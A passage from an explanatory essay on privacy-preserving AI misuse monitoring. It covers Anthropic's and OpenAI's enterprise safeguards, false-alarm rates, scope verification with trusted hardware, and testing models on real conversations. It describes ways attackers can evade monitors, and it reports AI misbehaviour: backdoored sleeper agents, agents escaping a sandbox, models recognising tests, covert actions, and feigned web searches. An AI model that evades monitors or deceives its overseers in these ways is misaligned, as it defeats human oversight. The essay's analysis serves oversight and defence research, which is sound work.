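Both systems have exceptions for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI's existing exception to ZDR still applies, and its staff review the flagged images. On Amazon's service, AWS may store and review such images itself and report them to the authorities.

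When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards, and Pogorelec reports that all the data stays in that company's environment. For customers without ZDR, Amazon retains all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models it retains only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. Retaining only flagged traffic protects more privacy but catches less misuse. If no single request in Houze's example triggered the classifier, Amazon would have no requests to examine together later.

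Anthropic has described EFS as giving customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", which overstates the privacy it provides. Under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no copy of the conversation after it answers. Under EFS, a copy stays in the customer's cloud account for as long as the monitoring requires, and an intruder could steal it or a court could demand it. This may not matter to a bank that already logs everything its staff do, but a company that chose ZDR so that no record would exist loses that protection.

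The monitoring software also needs readable text, so even when a customer holds the encryption key, the monitor must be able to use that key or receive the decrypted text. Anthropic notes that customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud company for reads and for data leaving the account, which suggests that the monitor fetches the stored text. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the keys, but its software still reads the content, and lacking the keys does not by itself stop an employee from changing that software. Sealed hardware could restrict such changes, and OpenAI has tested its monitoring alongside sealed inference, but the August announcement does not explain where decryption happens.

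OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper in September. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the approach is feasible because security teams have worked with derived signals for a generation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Gogia says verification is the hard part. A customer can check which files are in its own storage, but it can't tell from those files what else the monitor looks for, or whether the monitor sends out more than a category.

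### Text without activations

The two companies' announcements mention prompts, responses, conversations and customer content but not activations, so their monitoring across requests appears to use only text. Probes can still run during each request, as they do in Anthropic's two-stage filter, and a provider could save their scores and combine them with the later search of the text.

Keeping the record as text makes sense because text takes up far less storage than activations and a customer's reviewer can understand it. A monitor that needs activations later can recompute them if the record is complete and the same model is still available. Recomputing them for every long session would take a lot of compute, so a provider would probably do it only for sessions that already looked suspicious.

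Little is lost for detecting misuse, since the evidence is mostly in what users ask for. For the model's own behaviour, the loss depends on the kind of failure. EFS can flag an agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI similarly wants to notice a system that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop. Both failures leave traces in the commands an agent runs and the instructions it receives. Deliberate underperformance may leave no such traces, even if the monitor can compare many weeks of conversations.

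### Ten thousand flags and ninety-five attacks

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are misuse. Its monitor catches 95% of misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. It raises:

- true flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- false flags: 0.1% of 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000
- all flags: about 10,095

Fewer than one in a hundred of the monitor's flags are correct, even though it is good by the standards of published tests. Alfano and colleagues' probe would raise about 56,000 false flags here, at its rate for ordinary coding sessions. The language model they compared it with would raise about 3,000, still far more than the 95 attacks.

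Somebody has to clear the other 10,000, which would take about 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. A provider with access to the text can hire specialists who see every flag, learn the monitor's common mistakes and correct it. Anthropic accepts that human review is still valuable for confirming misuse and clearing false alarms, but says the customer's own people should do it, since they are already trained and authorized to see the material. Customers must therefore staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

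This is a reasonable answer for a large bank. Its analysts, unlike an outside reviewer, know which team is testing the bank's own defences this week. Dividing the work among 1,000 customers also makes it manageable, because each would have about ten flags to check.

The drawback is that more than 900 of the 1,000 customers' security teams would see only false alarms, because at most 95 customers would have a real attack. Some teams would start closing alerts unread. A small firm may have nobody qualified to judge whether a biology question is dangerous, and no team could compare its cases with those of other customers.

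The provider also learns less about its own errors. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners use the EFS data to train models or classifiers. That protects customers, but it deprives the provider of new examples for calibrating a monitor. Customers could instead report whether each flag was right, without sharing any text. Ten thousand reports of false alarms would show that the threshold was too low, but not which kinds of conversation triggered them.

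A second automated check would help more. Suppose a slower classifier confirms 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. About 86 true and 100 false flags would remain, so nearly half would be correct. In practice, the two monitors would make some of the same mistakes, because a penetration tester's work looks like an attack to any classifier, so a smaller share of the remaining flags would be correct. The second check would still remove most of the flags that people would otherwise have to review.

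The problem is harder for OpenAI, because it may act on the signal without seeing the text. If it suspended every flagged customer in the first example, it would be acting on about a hundred harmless conversations for each one that involved misuse. It can reduce these errors by acting only on severe or repeated signals. A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can check its own records and send OpenAI the relevant text. A hospital or law firm may therefore have to choose between losing the service and disclosing what ZDR was supposed to keep private.

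### When the customer is the attacker

Having a customer review its own flags works well when the customer is a victim of the misuse. If a thief uses a bank's stolen credentials to attack other companies, the bank wants to know, and its security team can cancel the credentials within minutes. This approach also mostly works when the misuse is by a dishonest employee, unless that employee is on the security team.

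A criminal group that has set up a company would receive the Safety Cases about its own attacks, and could use them to learn which behaviour the monitor detects. It could then change its method and mark the old cases as false alarms.

OpenAI's design handles this better, at least in theory, because OpenAI gets the category and severity of each alert whatever the customer does. It can therefore act against an account whose owner ignores a series of severe alerts. Gogia says Anthropic's original retention policy sought enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI's plan leaves that evidence with the customer and gives the alert to OpenAI.

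With EFS, Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's position and in one respect beyond it, because it describes the flags as going directly to the customer. Anthropic also chooses which organisations are eligible, checks on individual requests continue, and an exception in its ZDR terms lets it store text where necessary to "combat misuse or harm". The September announcement doesn't explain how that exception works when the only lasting copy of the text belongs to the customer suspected of misuse.

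AWS takes a more practical approach in its general rules for Bedrock. If it detects a possible violation, it may ask the customer for information, and it may suspend a customer that doesn't respond. The account holder then has to explain the activity, and AWS doesn't have to read anything first. A determined attacker can invent an explanation, but has to do so convincingly and repeatedly.

Customers can also weaken this monitoring by deleting data. The Stack reports that customers must still store the data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, but under their own retention policies. If a customer deletes everything after a day, a monitor that needs a month of history has nothing to compare. A customer that controls the keys can have the same effect by withdrawing them. An attacker could also keep thousands of ordinary conversations and delete only the few that would reveal the misuse.

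The provider could detect missing records without keeping any text, since it counts requests for billing. If it answered 10,000 requests from an account on Tuesday and finds 9,993 records in storage, seven are missing. To detect altered records too, it could save a short cryptographic fingerprint of each one, which changes if anybody edits the text. The fingerprint would need a random number mixed in and stored with the record. Without that number, someone at the provider could test guesses about a short prompt, just as an attacker can with activations. Neither company's announcement describes such checks, although both could add them with ordinary technology. The checks would reveal that text was missing but could not recover it, so the provider would also need a rule, such as suspending any account whose records don't match.

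Storing each customer's text separately also makes it harder to connect attacks on different customers. Suppose a thief with credentials from two companies sends four of the seven requests through one and three through the other. The first company's monitor reaches a factor of 81 and the second's reaches 27. Neither is close to 1,000, but multiplied together they give 2,187. A monitor that could read both stores might link the requests, but competing banks would probably object to a program that compares their conversations. OpenAI could notice the similarity if both cases were suspicious enough to produce a signal. The division between cloud companies adds to the problem because AWS doesn't share the text it retains with the models' developers.

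### Reporting only on groups

A provider can learn about misuse without anybody opening individual conversations if software reads them all and reports only on large groups. Anthropic introduced a system of this kind, Clio, in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, and applied it to a million conversations with Claude. It works in four steps:

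1. A language model reads each conversation and writes short notes on matters such as its topic, leaving out personal details.
2. Software converts the notes to embeddings and groups those that are close together.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private information.
4. The system discards groups that include too few people or conversations, checks the remaining summaries for private details, and arranges them by theme for analysts.

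Anthropic used Clio to find and remove a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to write spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke its rules. It also found that its classifiers were wrongly flagging people who asked for help with their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who were calculating attack damage. A reviewer checking flags one by one would take much longer to notice either pattern, and each customer reviewing EFS flags would see only a few of them.

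Clio protects privacy partly by reporting only groups above a minimum size, which also limits the misuse it can detect. If the minimum were 1,000 conversations, the 100 cases of misuse in the earlier example would not appear as their own group, even if all of them were about the same weapon. They would be part of a larger group with a title like "chemistry questions". A lower minimum would reveal more misuse, but also more about small groups of innocent people. The finished reports were also not enough for Anthropic to act on, because it had to trace suspicious groups back to accounts.

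Later work has mainly studied how people use AI. Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, which matches conversations to the tasks of different occupations. OpenAI used automated classifiers for a large study of ChatGPT in 2025 so that researchers did not have to read messages. Clio's privacy depends on language models following instructions to omit personal details, which they may fail to do. In *Urania* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues designed a similar system with differential privacy, the guarantee discussed earlier for noisy activations. Here it limits how much one person's data can affect the published report.

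That guarantee sets a numerical limit on what group reports can reveal. If ε is 1 for each account, a given report is at most 2.7 times as likely with one attacker's conversations included as without them, so it can hardly reveal a lone attacker. If ten accounts act together, the limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a report could expose them. Group reports are therefore better suited to detecting spam networks and new trends in misuse than to detecting one careful person with a single account. A provider that relied on them would still need something like EFS to catch that person.

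## Proving what a hidden monitor does and does not look for

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing both let a provider's software read customers' conversations, on the understanding that it looks only for a few kinds of serious harm. A provider could widen such a monitor from biological weapons to political opinions without the knowledge of customers, who can't see its code or instructions. Signed agreements, sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs can show customers which monitor ran, but they cannot fully show what a trained classifier responds to and may not reveal a second monitor running elsewhere. People therefore still have to test the classifiers and inspect the company.

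### How little it takes to widen a monitor

What a monitor looks for is often set outside its code. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of classifiers that anyone can download, applies whatever written policy a developer gives it. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*, developers can revise the policy while the model is in use. This helps when a new kind of attack appears, but replacing "requests for help making a pathogen" with "support for an opposition party" would also change what the monitor looks for without changing its code.

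Probes are harder to check because they have no written policy. For a model with 5,120 activations per token, a probe for biological weapons and a probe for political opinions both consist of 5,120 weights and a bias, and nobody can tell which is which by inspecting those numbers.

A short output doesn't guarantee that a monitor's scope is narrow either. OpenAI's staff receive only a category and a severity from Private Safety Processing, but the category could be "trade union organiser" instead of "cyberattack" without making the output much longer.

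### A plan that both sides sign

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that the provider and the customer both sign a Plan. An open-source language model then classifies the text inside an attested trusted execution environment (TEE), following only that Plan. Both must sign again to change the scope. The proposal is mainly for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), who could verify the scope while the provider still received the results it needs.

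A Plan is a short program that lists what data goes in, what the TEE does with it and what comes out. Some steps are ordinary code, whose exact text both parties sign, and others are instructions to a named language model. The TEE creates a pair of keys, publishes the encryption key and keeps the decryption key, which only the same approved program can use. The provider encrypts each conversation with the published key and stores the result, which it cannot decrypt.

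Suppose the law firm from the earlier example signs a Plan that allows only yes-or-no questions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. The provider then submits two questions. The first is whether any conversation seeks help breaking into a computer system without permission, and the second is whether any conversation criticises the government.

| Step in the TEE | Question about break-ins | Question about the government |
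|---|---|---|
| Check both signatures on the Plan | Valid | Valid |
| A language model compares the question with the agreed scope | Allowed | Rejected |
| The classifier reads the conversations | Yes | Never happens |
| An output filter checks the form of the answer | A single yes or no, as agreed | Nothing to check |
| The provider learns | The answer | Only that the question was out of scope |

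To get an answer to the second question, the provider would have to change the Plan, and the TEE would not run the new version without the firm's signature.

An open-source prototype runs this process on real sealed hardware. In its sample Plan, a user uploads her own chats, and an AI company may ask only what percentage of them concern work. A 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 sorts the chats, and the company receives only counts, not text, with groups of at least three. The prototype isn't ready for confidential data. Anyone can sign in as both parties, and nobody with a motive to cheat has tried to break it yet.

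By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a classifier of this size needs roughly 160,000 times as many operations per token as a probe. The Plan could include a probe as a low-compute first stage, but the customer would then have to accept a list of weights that it can't interpret.

The signatures also don't make the classifier accurate. A model that follows a signed Plan can still miss attacks and raise false alarms, as Kimi K3 did when it worked from a written policy.

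### What the signatures leave open

The model that checks each question against the scope can make mistakes too. It might approve "Does this user belong to an extremist group that might want a biological weapon?" because the question mentions biological weapons, even though the answer reveals something about the user's politics. The customer can try such questions on its own copy of the checking model before signing, but won't think of all of them.

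A provider could also learn a lot by asking many permitted questions. One thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, which is enough to specify about 59 tokens from Llama's vocabulary of 128,000. The Plan should therefore limit the number of questions as well as their subject.

The second signature makes monitoring slower to adapt. If a new kind of attack appears, a provider with 1,000 customers needs 1,000 signatures before it can search for that attack, and a customer that is carrying it out has a reason to delay. The provider could suspend anyone who doesn't sign, but then the signature protects only customers that can do without the provider. A large bank could probably negotiate, while a small firm would have to accept the provider's terms. The small firm would still know that the scope of monitoring had changed, which it might never learn under an ordinary contract.

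With limited safety signals, a wrongly flagged customer may have to disclose confidential text to clear itself. The proposal has a good solution to this problem. Suppose the classifier flags the law firm because a client has named its merger "Project Anthrax". The firm can propose a second question, such as whether "Anthrax" is the name of a business deal in the documents. The TEE answers it under instructions that both parties have signed. If the answer is yes, the provider can drop the case without reading anything. A dishonest customer might use appeals to find out what gets past the classifier, so the designers suggest a public record of every failed appeal, without the text.

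The Plan's largest gap is that it controls only what happens inside the TEE. If the main model runs on ordinary servers, the provider has the conversation in plaintext before encrypting it and could pass a copy to a monitor that no Plan covers. Running the main model in a TEE too would prevent this, provided the hardware is secure. A fellow at MIRI considers it unclear whether the security assumptions behind TEEs are acceptable for this kind of use. As with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a copy of each conversation also remains in storage.

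### What a public log of code proves

A customer can use attestation to check which program is running now, but may also want to know what ran last month. Miller describes public logs that keep certificates and code changes over time, so that an auditor can check later what ran on a particular day. A common way to protect such a log is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. If a provider widened its monitor for the week of an election and afterwards removed that change from the log, every later fingerprint would change, and anyone with an old copy of the log could detect the edit. With a reproducible build, an auditor can trace a program's logged fingerprint back to readable source code.

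The same evidence can show that a promised monitor is running. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) address the risk that developers falsely advertise safety measures. In their system, the developer runs an AI agent and an open-source safety filter inside a TEE, which produces a proof that the filter ran before the agent responded. The proof would be equally valid if the filter missed most attacks.

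None of this proves that a learned classifier flags only what its description says. People can use a log to identify all 31 billion of a classifier's weights and still not know what those weights do. Whoever trained the classifier could have taught it to flag a particular politician's name as well, and the source code, build and certificate would still be correct. Anthropic deliberately trained a hidden condition of this kind into its "sleeper agent" model.

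Testing helps if the tester guesses what to look for. If the politician's name occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including it. A targeted test is more informative. If the classifier flags none of 10,000 conversations about politics, the tester can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 0.03% of conversations like those. It might still flag political conversations in another language.

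A general-purpose model with a written policy is easier to trust than a classifier the provider trained itself, because the customer can read the policy and a model from an unrelated company is less likely to contain a condition that benefits the provider.

### Proving a score without revealing the classifier

A provider that wants to keep its classifier secret can instead publish a commitment, which is a hash (a short fingerprint) of the weights mixed with a random number. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each score, showing that it knows weights that match the hash and that those weights give this score on these activations.

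In the earlier examples, the probe (1, −1) gave the activations (3, 1) a score of 2. If the provider commits to this probe but secretly uses (0, 1), it gets a score of 1 and cannot produce a valid proof for that score. Jandali and colleagues call this property soundness. They also describe completeness, which means an honest provider can convince the customer. The proof doesn't reveal the probe, but enough scores can still reveal it.

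Proving the probe's arithmetic should take relatively little computation, because it involves only a few thousand multiplications. But the customer also needs to know that the activations came from its own conversation, and proving that means proving every layer of the language model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best such proofs take thousands of times as long as ordinary inference. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a time of minutes per query for large models. A provider might be able to produce these proofs for a few disputed alerts, but not for all its traffic.

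For services that already hide the prompt from the host, Pal and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation. The user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the hidden prompt, arranged so that they don't affect the real text, and compares the model's output for those tokens with answers a trusted party computed in advance. With a 100-token prompt, the host has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three positions. Repeated runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9 on the researchers' measure, while even one step of further training changed the output by at least 471, so the check can easily detect a substituted model.

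The experiments used language models with up to 8 billion parameters, but a customer could check an encrypted text classifier in the same way. The check can miss a host that leaves out real tokens but keeps all the test tokens. A host that drops one random token from the 100-token prompt passes about 97% of the time.

Signatures from trusted hardware are another substitute for a full proof. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, quotes Anthropic's commitment to build a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. If providers also signed safety alerts, each alert would identify the version of the monitor that produced it. Customers would again have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Like a zero-knowledge proof, a signature also doesn't show what the classifier responds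 to.

### Publishing a classifier or keeping it secret

The simplest way to let customers check a classifier is to publish it, but attackers can then practise on their own copy. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. An attacker who tries 100 wordings on a private copy has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that works, and can send only that one to the provider. If the classifier is secret, the attacker has to experiment on the live service and will fail an average of 19 times before succeeding, and the provider can record each failure. Real rewordings aren't independent, but an attacker with the weights can also do better than random guessing by calculating which changes lower the classifier's score.

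Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring uses open models and so has this weakness. A customer could also test at home which instructions fool the classifier, such as an order to answer no, and then hide them in a conversation. One proposed defence is for the Plan to name several models and for the TEE to choose one at random. If there are four models, an instruction that fools only one of them usually fails. Another is to let each party add a secret detector that can return only a very short answer. Secret detectors make attacks harder, but they also make part of the monitor secret again.

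Customers and attackers mostly want different information. Customers want to know what the monitor looks for and have little use for its weights. An attacker gains little from learning that a provider looks for biological weapons, for example, since any serious attacker already assumes so. The provider could therefore publish its policy in full and keep the weights secret, if someone could check that the two match.

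*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a procedure for checking what AI computers have been doing, which could be adapted to prove what a hidden monitor does and does not look for. The inspected party hands over signed hashes of its records but keeps the records themselves. The inspector later picks some of the records at random, and a secure environment examines them and releases only what both sides agreed to disclose.

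A provider could publish a hash of its classifier every week in the same way. If it widened the classifier for four weeks of a year, an auditor who examined ten randomly chosen weeks would have a 59% chance of including at least one of the four. Examining 26 weeks would raise the chance to 94%. The auditor's tests would still have to detect the change in the widened version.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of the kind of environment this requires. It runs safety tests on a Llama-3.1 model inside a TEE, for cases where the provider and the auditor don't trust each other. It keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the test questions hidden from the provider. Hiding the questions would be especially useful for checking a monitor, because a provider that knew them could train the monitor to ignore political conversations in the test and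 flag them elsewhere.

### What outside assessors can reach

A hash covers only the monitor that the provider chose to commit to. Finding an undisclosed monitor requires people who can read internal code and talk to engineers. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends that such assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The same method would suit a claim like "we search customers' text only for signs of cyber and biological attacks".

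No outside assessor has yet announced plans to test such a claim at OpenAI. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI introduced four organisations that will examine its safety work, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments "focus on alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use".

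| Organisation | Subject of the first assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight in training, testing or internal use |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests |

METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of monitors, which comes closest to proving what a hidden monitor does and does not look for. But the announced scope of the first phase does not include monitors of customer traffic, such as Private Safety Processing.

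The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI give some idea of how those monitors might be assessed. Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access to selected models, tests and records, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule for confidential monitors would leave customers with very little information.

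Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned an undisclosed monitor and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

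Critics consider this access too narrow. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. These limits would matter even more in a search for an undisclosed monitor, because the assessors wouldn't know which system or which engineer to ask about.

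Assessors may not need to read customers' conversations to check how a provider monitors them. They could examine the code, the list of alert categories and the records of where data goes, then send invented conversations through an ordinary account to see which ones raise alerts. They would have to repeat these checks, because a provider can change its monitor after they leave. A public log would show them when the monitor had changed.

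## The dispute over watching users or watching models

A monitor reads everybody's conversations even if its scope is narrow and audited, and some critics think AI companies shouldn't run one at all. Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal and now runs the sealed chatbot Confer, wants companies to watch their models instead of the people using them. The companies reply that some attacks show up only in real traffic. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that a company can find much of a model's everyday misbehaviour by testing it on conversations that users agreed to share. Such tests reveal almost nothing about which customers are attackers.

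### Scoring everyone for "badness"

Marlinspike made his case to the economist Tyler Cowen on October 10, 2026. Conversations with Tyler published the interview on November 25 as *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance (Ep. 297)*. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he described misuse monitoring as scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst cases to human reviewers. He thinks this surveillance is larger and more efficient than any before it. It is also unusually intimate, because people confide in a chatbot as they would in a friend, while the company stores the chat for training and analysis.

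Marlinspike also told Cowen that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect. He had explained why in a 2013 essay, *We Should All Have Something to Hide*. Voters could hardly have decided to legalise marijuana, for example, if nobody had ever used it illegally. A monitor that caught every breach of the current rules would make that kind of change much harder.

This is a good argument against a broad monitor, but it is weaker against one that looks only for biological weapons, because a society can decide whether to allow the release of a pathogen without anyone trying it first. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore answer that their new systems look for a few severe harms and show their staff little or no text. Marlinspike could reply that a company can later use the same software to look for something else, so customers need ways to check what it looks for.

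The companies have a better answer when the same request is harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Suppose two people each ask a model to list the machines on a network that run outdated mail software. One works for the network's owner and the other has stolen an employee's password. An honest model with no bad tendencies might help both, and testing the model would not reveal the thief. The provider could train the model to refuse both, but then it would be useless to people who defend networks.

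Marlinspike proposes that labs train narrow models, each to recognise one kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general models. The proposal is mainly aimed at finding deception and other faults in the general models themselves. It would also help with some misuse, because a lab that finds its model too willing to explain nerve agents can train it to refuse.

### Using AI to examine AI

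Cowen asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts, and mentioned the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a sandbox, an environment meant to contain them, and gotten into the site's systems. Marlinspike said using AI to watch AI does count.

The investigation of that breach shows that a model's own records can reveal a lot but are hard to read. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, including their written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the transcripts. METR warned that these models were often unreliable. A lab that followed Marlinspike's advice would have to show that its narrow models find what they are supposed to find, as it would with a misuse classifier.

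Transluce has a related proposal, which is so far only a research plan. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one model, the overseer, on a large collection of experiments on another model, so that people can ask it questions such as whether the other model has a hidden objective. The overseer would have to turn each question into something testable and produce the evidence. Transluce would train a single general overseer, while Marlinspike suggests many narrow ones, but both proposals involve training on experiments on models.

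### When a model recognises the test

A lab can write its own test conversations, which exposes nobody's data, but models often recognise them as tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to zero, partly because the model was better at recognising the tests. When researchers suppressed the part of its activations that represented being in a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They needed access to the model's internals to discover this, but not to any customer's data.

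OpenAI and Apollo Research had a similar problem when they trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions. The training reduced the rate of these actions in their tests from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the share of cases in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5% over the same period, so some of the improvement was probably a response to being tested.

Test writers can try to make test conversations more realistic. Ivanov reports building tests for scheming that models couldn't distinguish from production data. If that holds for newer models, it would remove one of the main reasons to test on real conversations, though a realistic test still covers only the situations its author thought of.

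A company's own staff can supply some of the others. OpenAI found the failures of its model for long tasks through internal use and turned them into new tests. Improving the model's results on these tests also made it safer in production. Staff consent to monitoring more readily than customers do, and their employer can read everything. But engineers at an AI company mostly write code, and few ask a model to summarise a merger agreement or explain a prescription.

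### Tests made from real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to learn how each OpenAI model would behave in real traffic before its release. They took conversations that users had with older models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

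The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The study excluded business customers, temporary chats and requests made through the developer interface.

The new model rarely suspected that these conversations were tests. The table gives results for GPT-5.2.

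| Sign of test awareness | Tests for scheming | Replies to past users' messages | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector (also GPT-5.2) classed the conversation as a test | 99.99% | 5.12% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 26.80% | 0.007% | 0.018% |
| The model reasoned about how it was being overseen | 61.87% | 0.076% | 0.12% |

Making the tests less sinister would not have been enough to disguise them, because the detector also recognised at least 98.9% of ordinary coding and mathematics tests, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

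The method gave useful but rough forecasts. Williams and colleagues compared it with tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before. Where both methods applied and the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the new method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while the older tests did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the new method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates barely changed.

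One fault was a form of deception in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their method would have caught this before release. For GPT-5.4 they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the live service, which engineers can probably reduce.

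They have made some progress on this with agents, whose work depends on files and websites that may have changed since the original session. In an experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, another model imitated the tools' responses. When that model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time and records of past tool use, a detector trying to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

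### What consenting users can't reveal

Rare failures are the hardest to find through testing. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a test on 1 million has about a 10% chance of including a case. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. Williams and colleagues suggest testing more heavily on the kinds of conversation where trouble is likely and correcting the statistics afterwards, but testers would need to know which kinds those are.

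The people who agree to share their conversations also differ from those who refuse. Tests made from consumers' chats could entirely miss deception by a model like the one Hollinsworth and colleagues studied, which lied only to business customers. A tester could edit the chats to look as if they came from a business, but would first have to guess that this mattered.

Outsiders have less data to work with. The public dataset WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish anonymised transcripts. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, their estimates of misbehaviour were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent traffic. They could still tell which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor could use this method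 to compare companies without seeing anyone's private chats, though it would be a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

Marlinspike's position therefore holds up quite well for common faults. The provider runs the new model in these tests, so it can also probe the model's activations without using live conversations. A provider that didn't probe live conversations would miss rare failures and those that occur only among customers who share no data. It could ask some of these customers to join a smaller monitoring programme.

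### Sealed hardware and private messages

Marlinspike thinks the large labs could offer private chatbots if they wanted to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, is more doubtful about AI inside messaging apps. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) begin by explaining that end-to-end encryption gives users a mathematical guarantee that the company operating the app can't read their messages. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone. When the features run on a company's server, they question whether a TEE is enough to keep messages private from the company.

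Other critics share this doubt. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* concludes that TEEs can't provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, points out that a TEE's guarantees of confidentiality, unaltered software and attestation must all hold at once. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg considers these guarantees especially unreliable against an opponent as powerful as Meta, which runs the servers for WhatsApp's AI features.

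Defenders of TEEs admit the weaknesses but compare TEEs with a different alternative. MIRI calls the reasons for using TEEs in AI governance compelling, despite the technology's many problems. Meta has patched all the privacy flaws that Trail of Bits found in WhatsApp's system. Such a system is a clear improvement for someone who already pastes messages into an ordinary chatbot, but it adds a risk for someone whose messages would otherwise stay on a few phones.

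In a group chat, the other members may have no say in whether AI processes their messages. If one of ten friends turns on AI summaries, the messages of the other nine go to the server too. EFF wants device makers to get opt-in consent before their AI can read encrypted conversations, and to let users switch that access off, but one friend's consent doesn't cover the others.

A safety monitor in the TEE would be even harder to justify here, because it would search people's messages to each other as well as their requests to a machine. Apple once proposed something similar for photographs.

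### Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage. The system had four stages:

1. The phone computed a short fingerprint of each photo, using a method called NeuralHash that gives similar images the same fingerprint.
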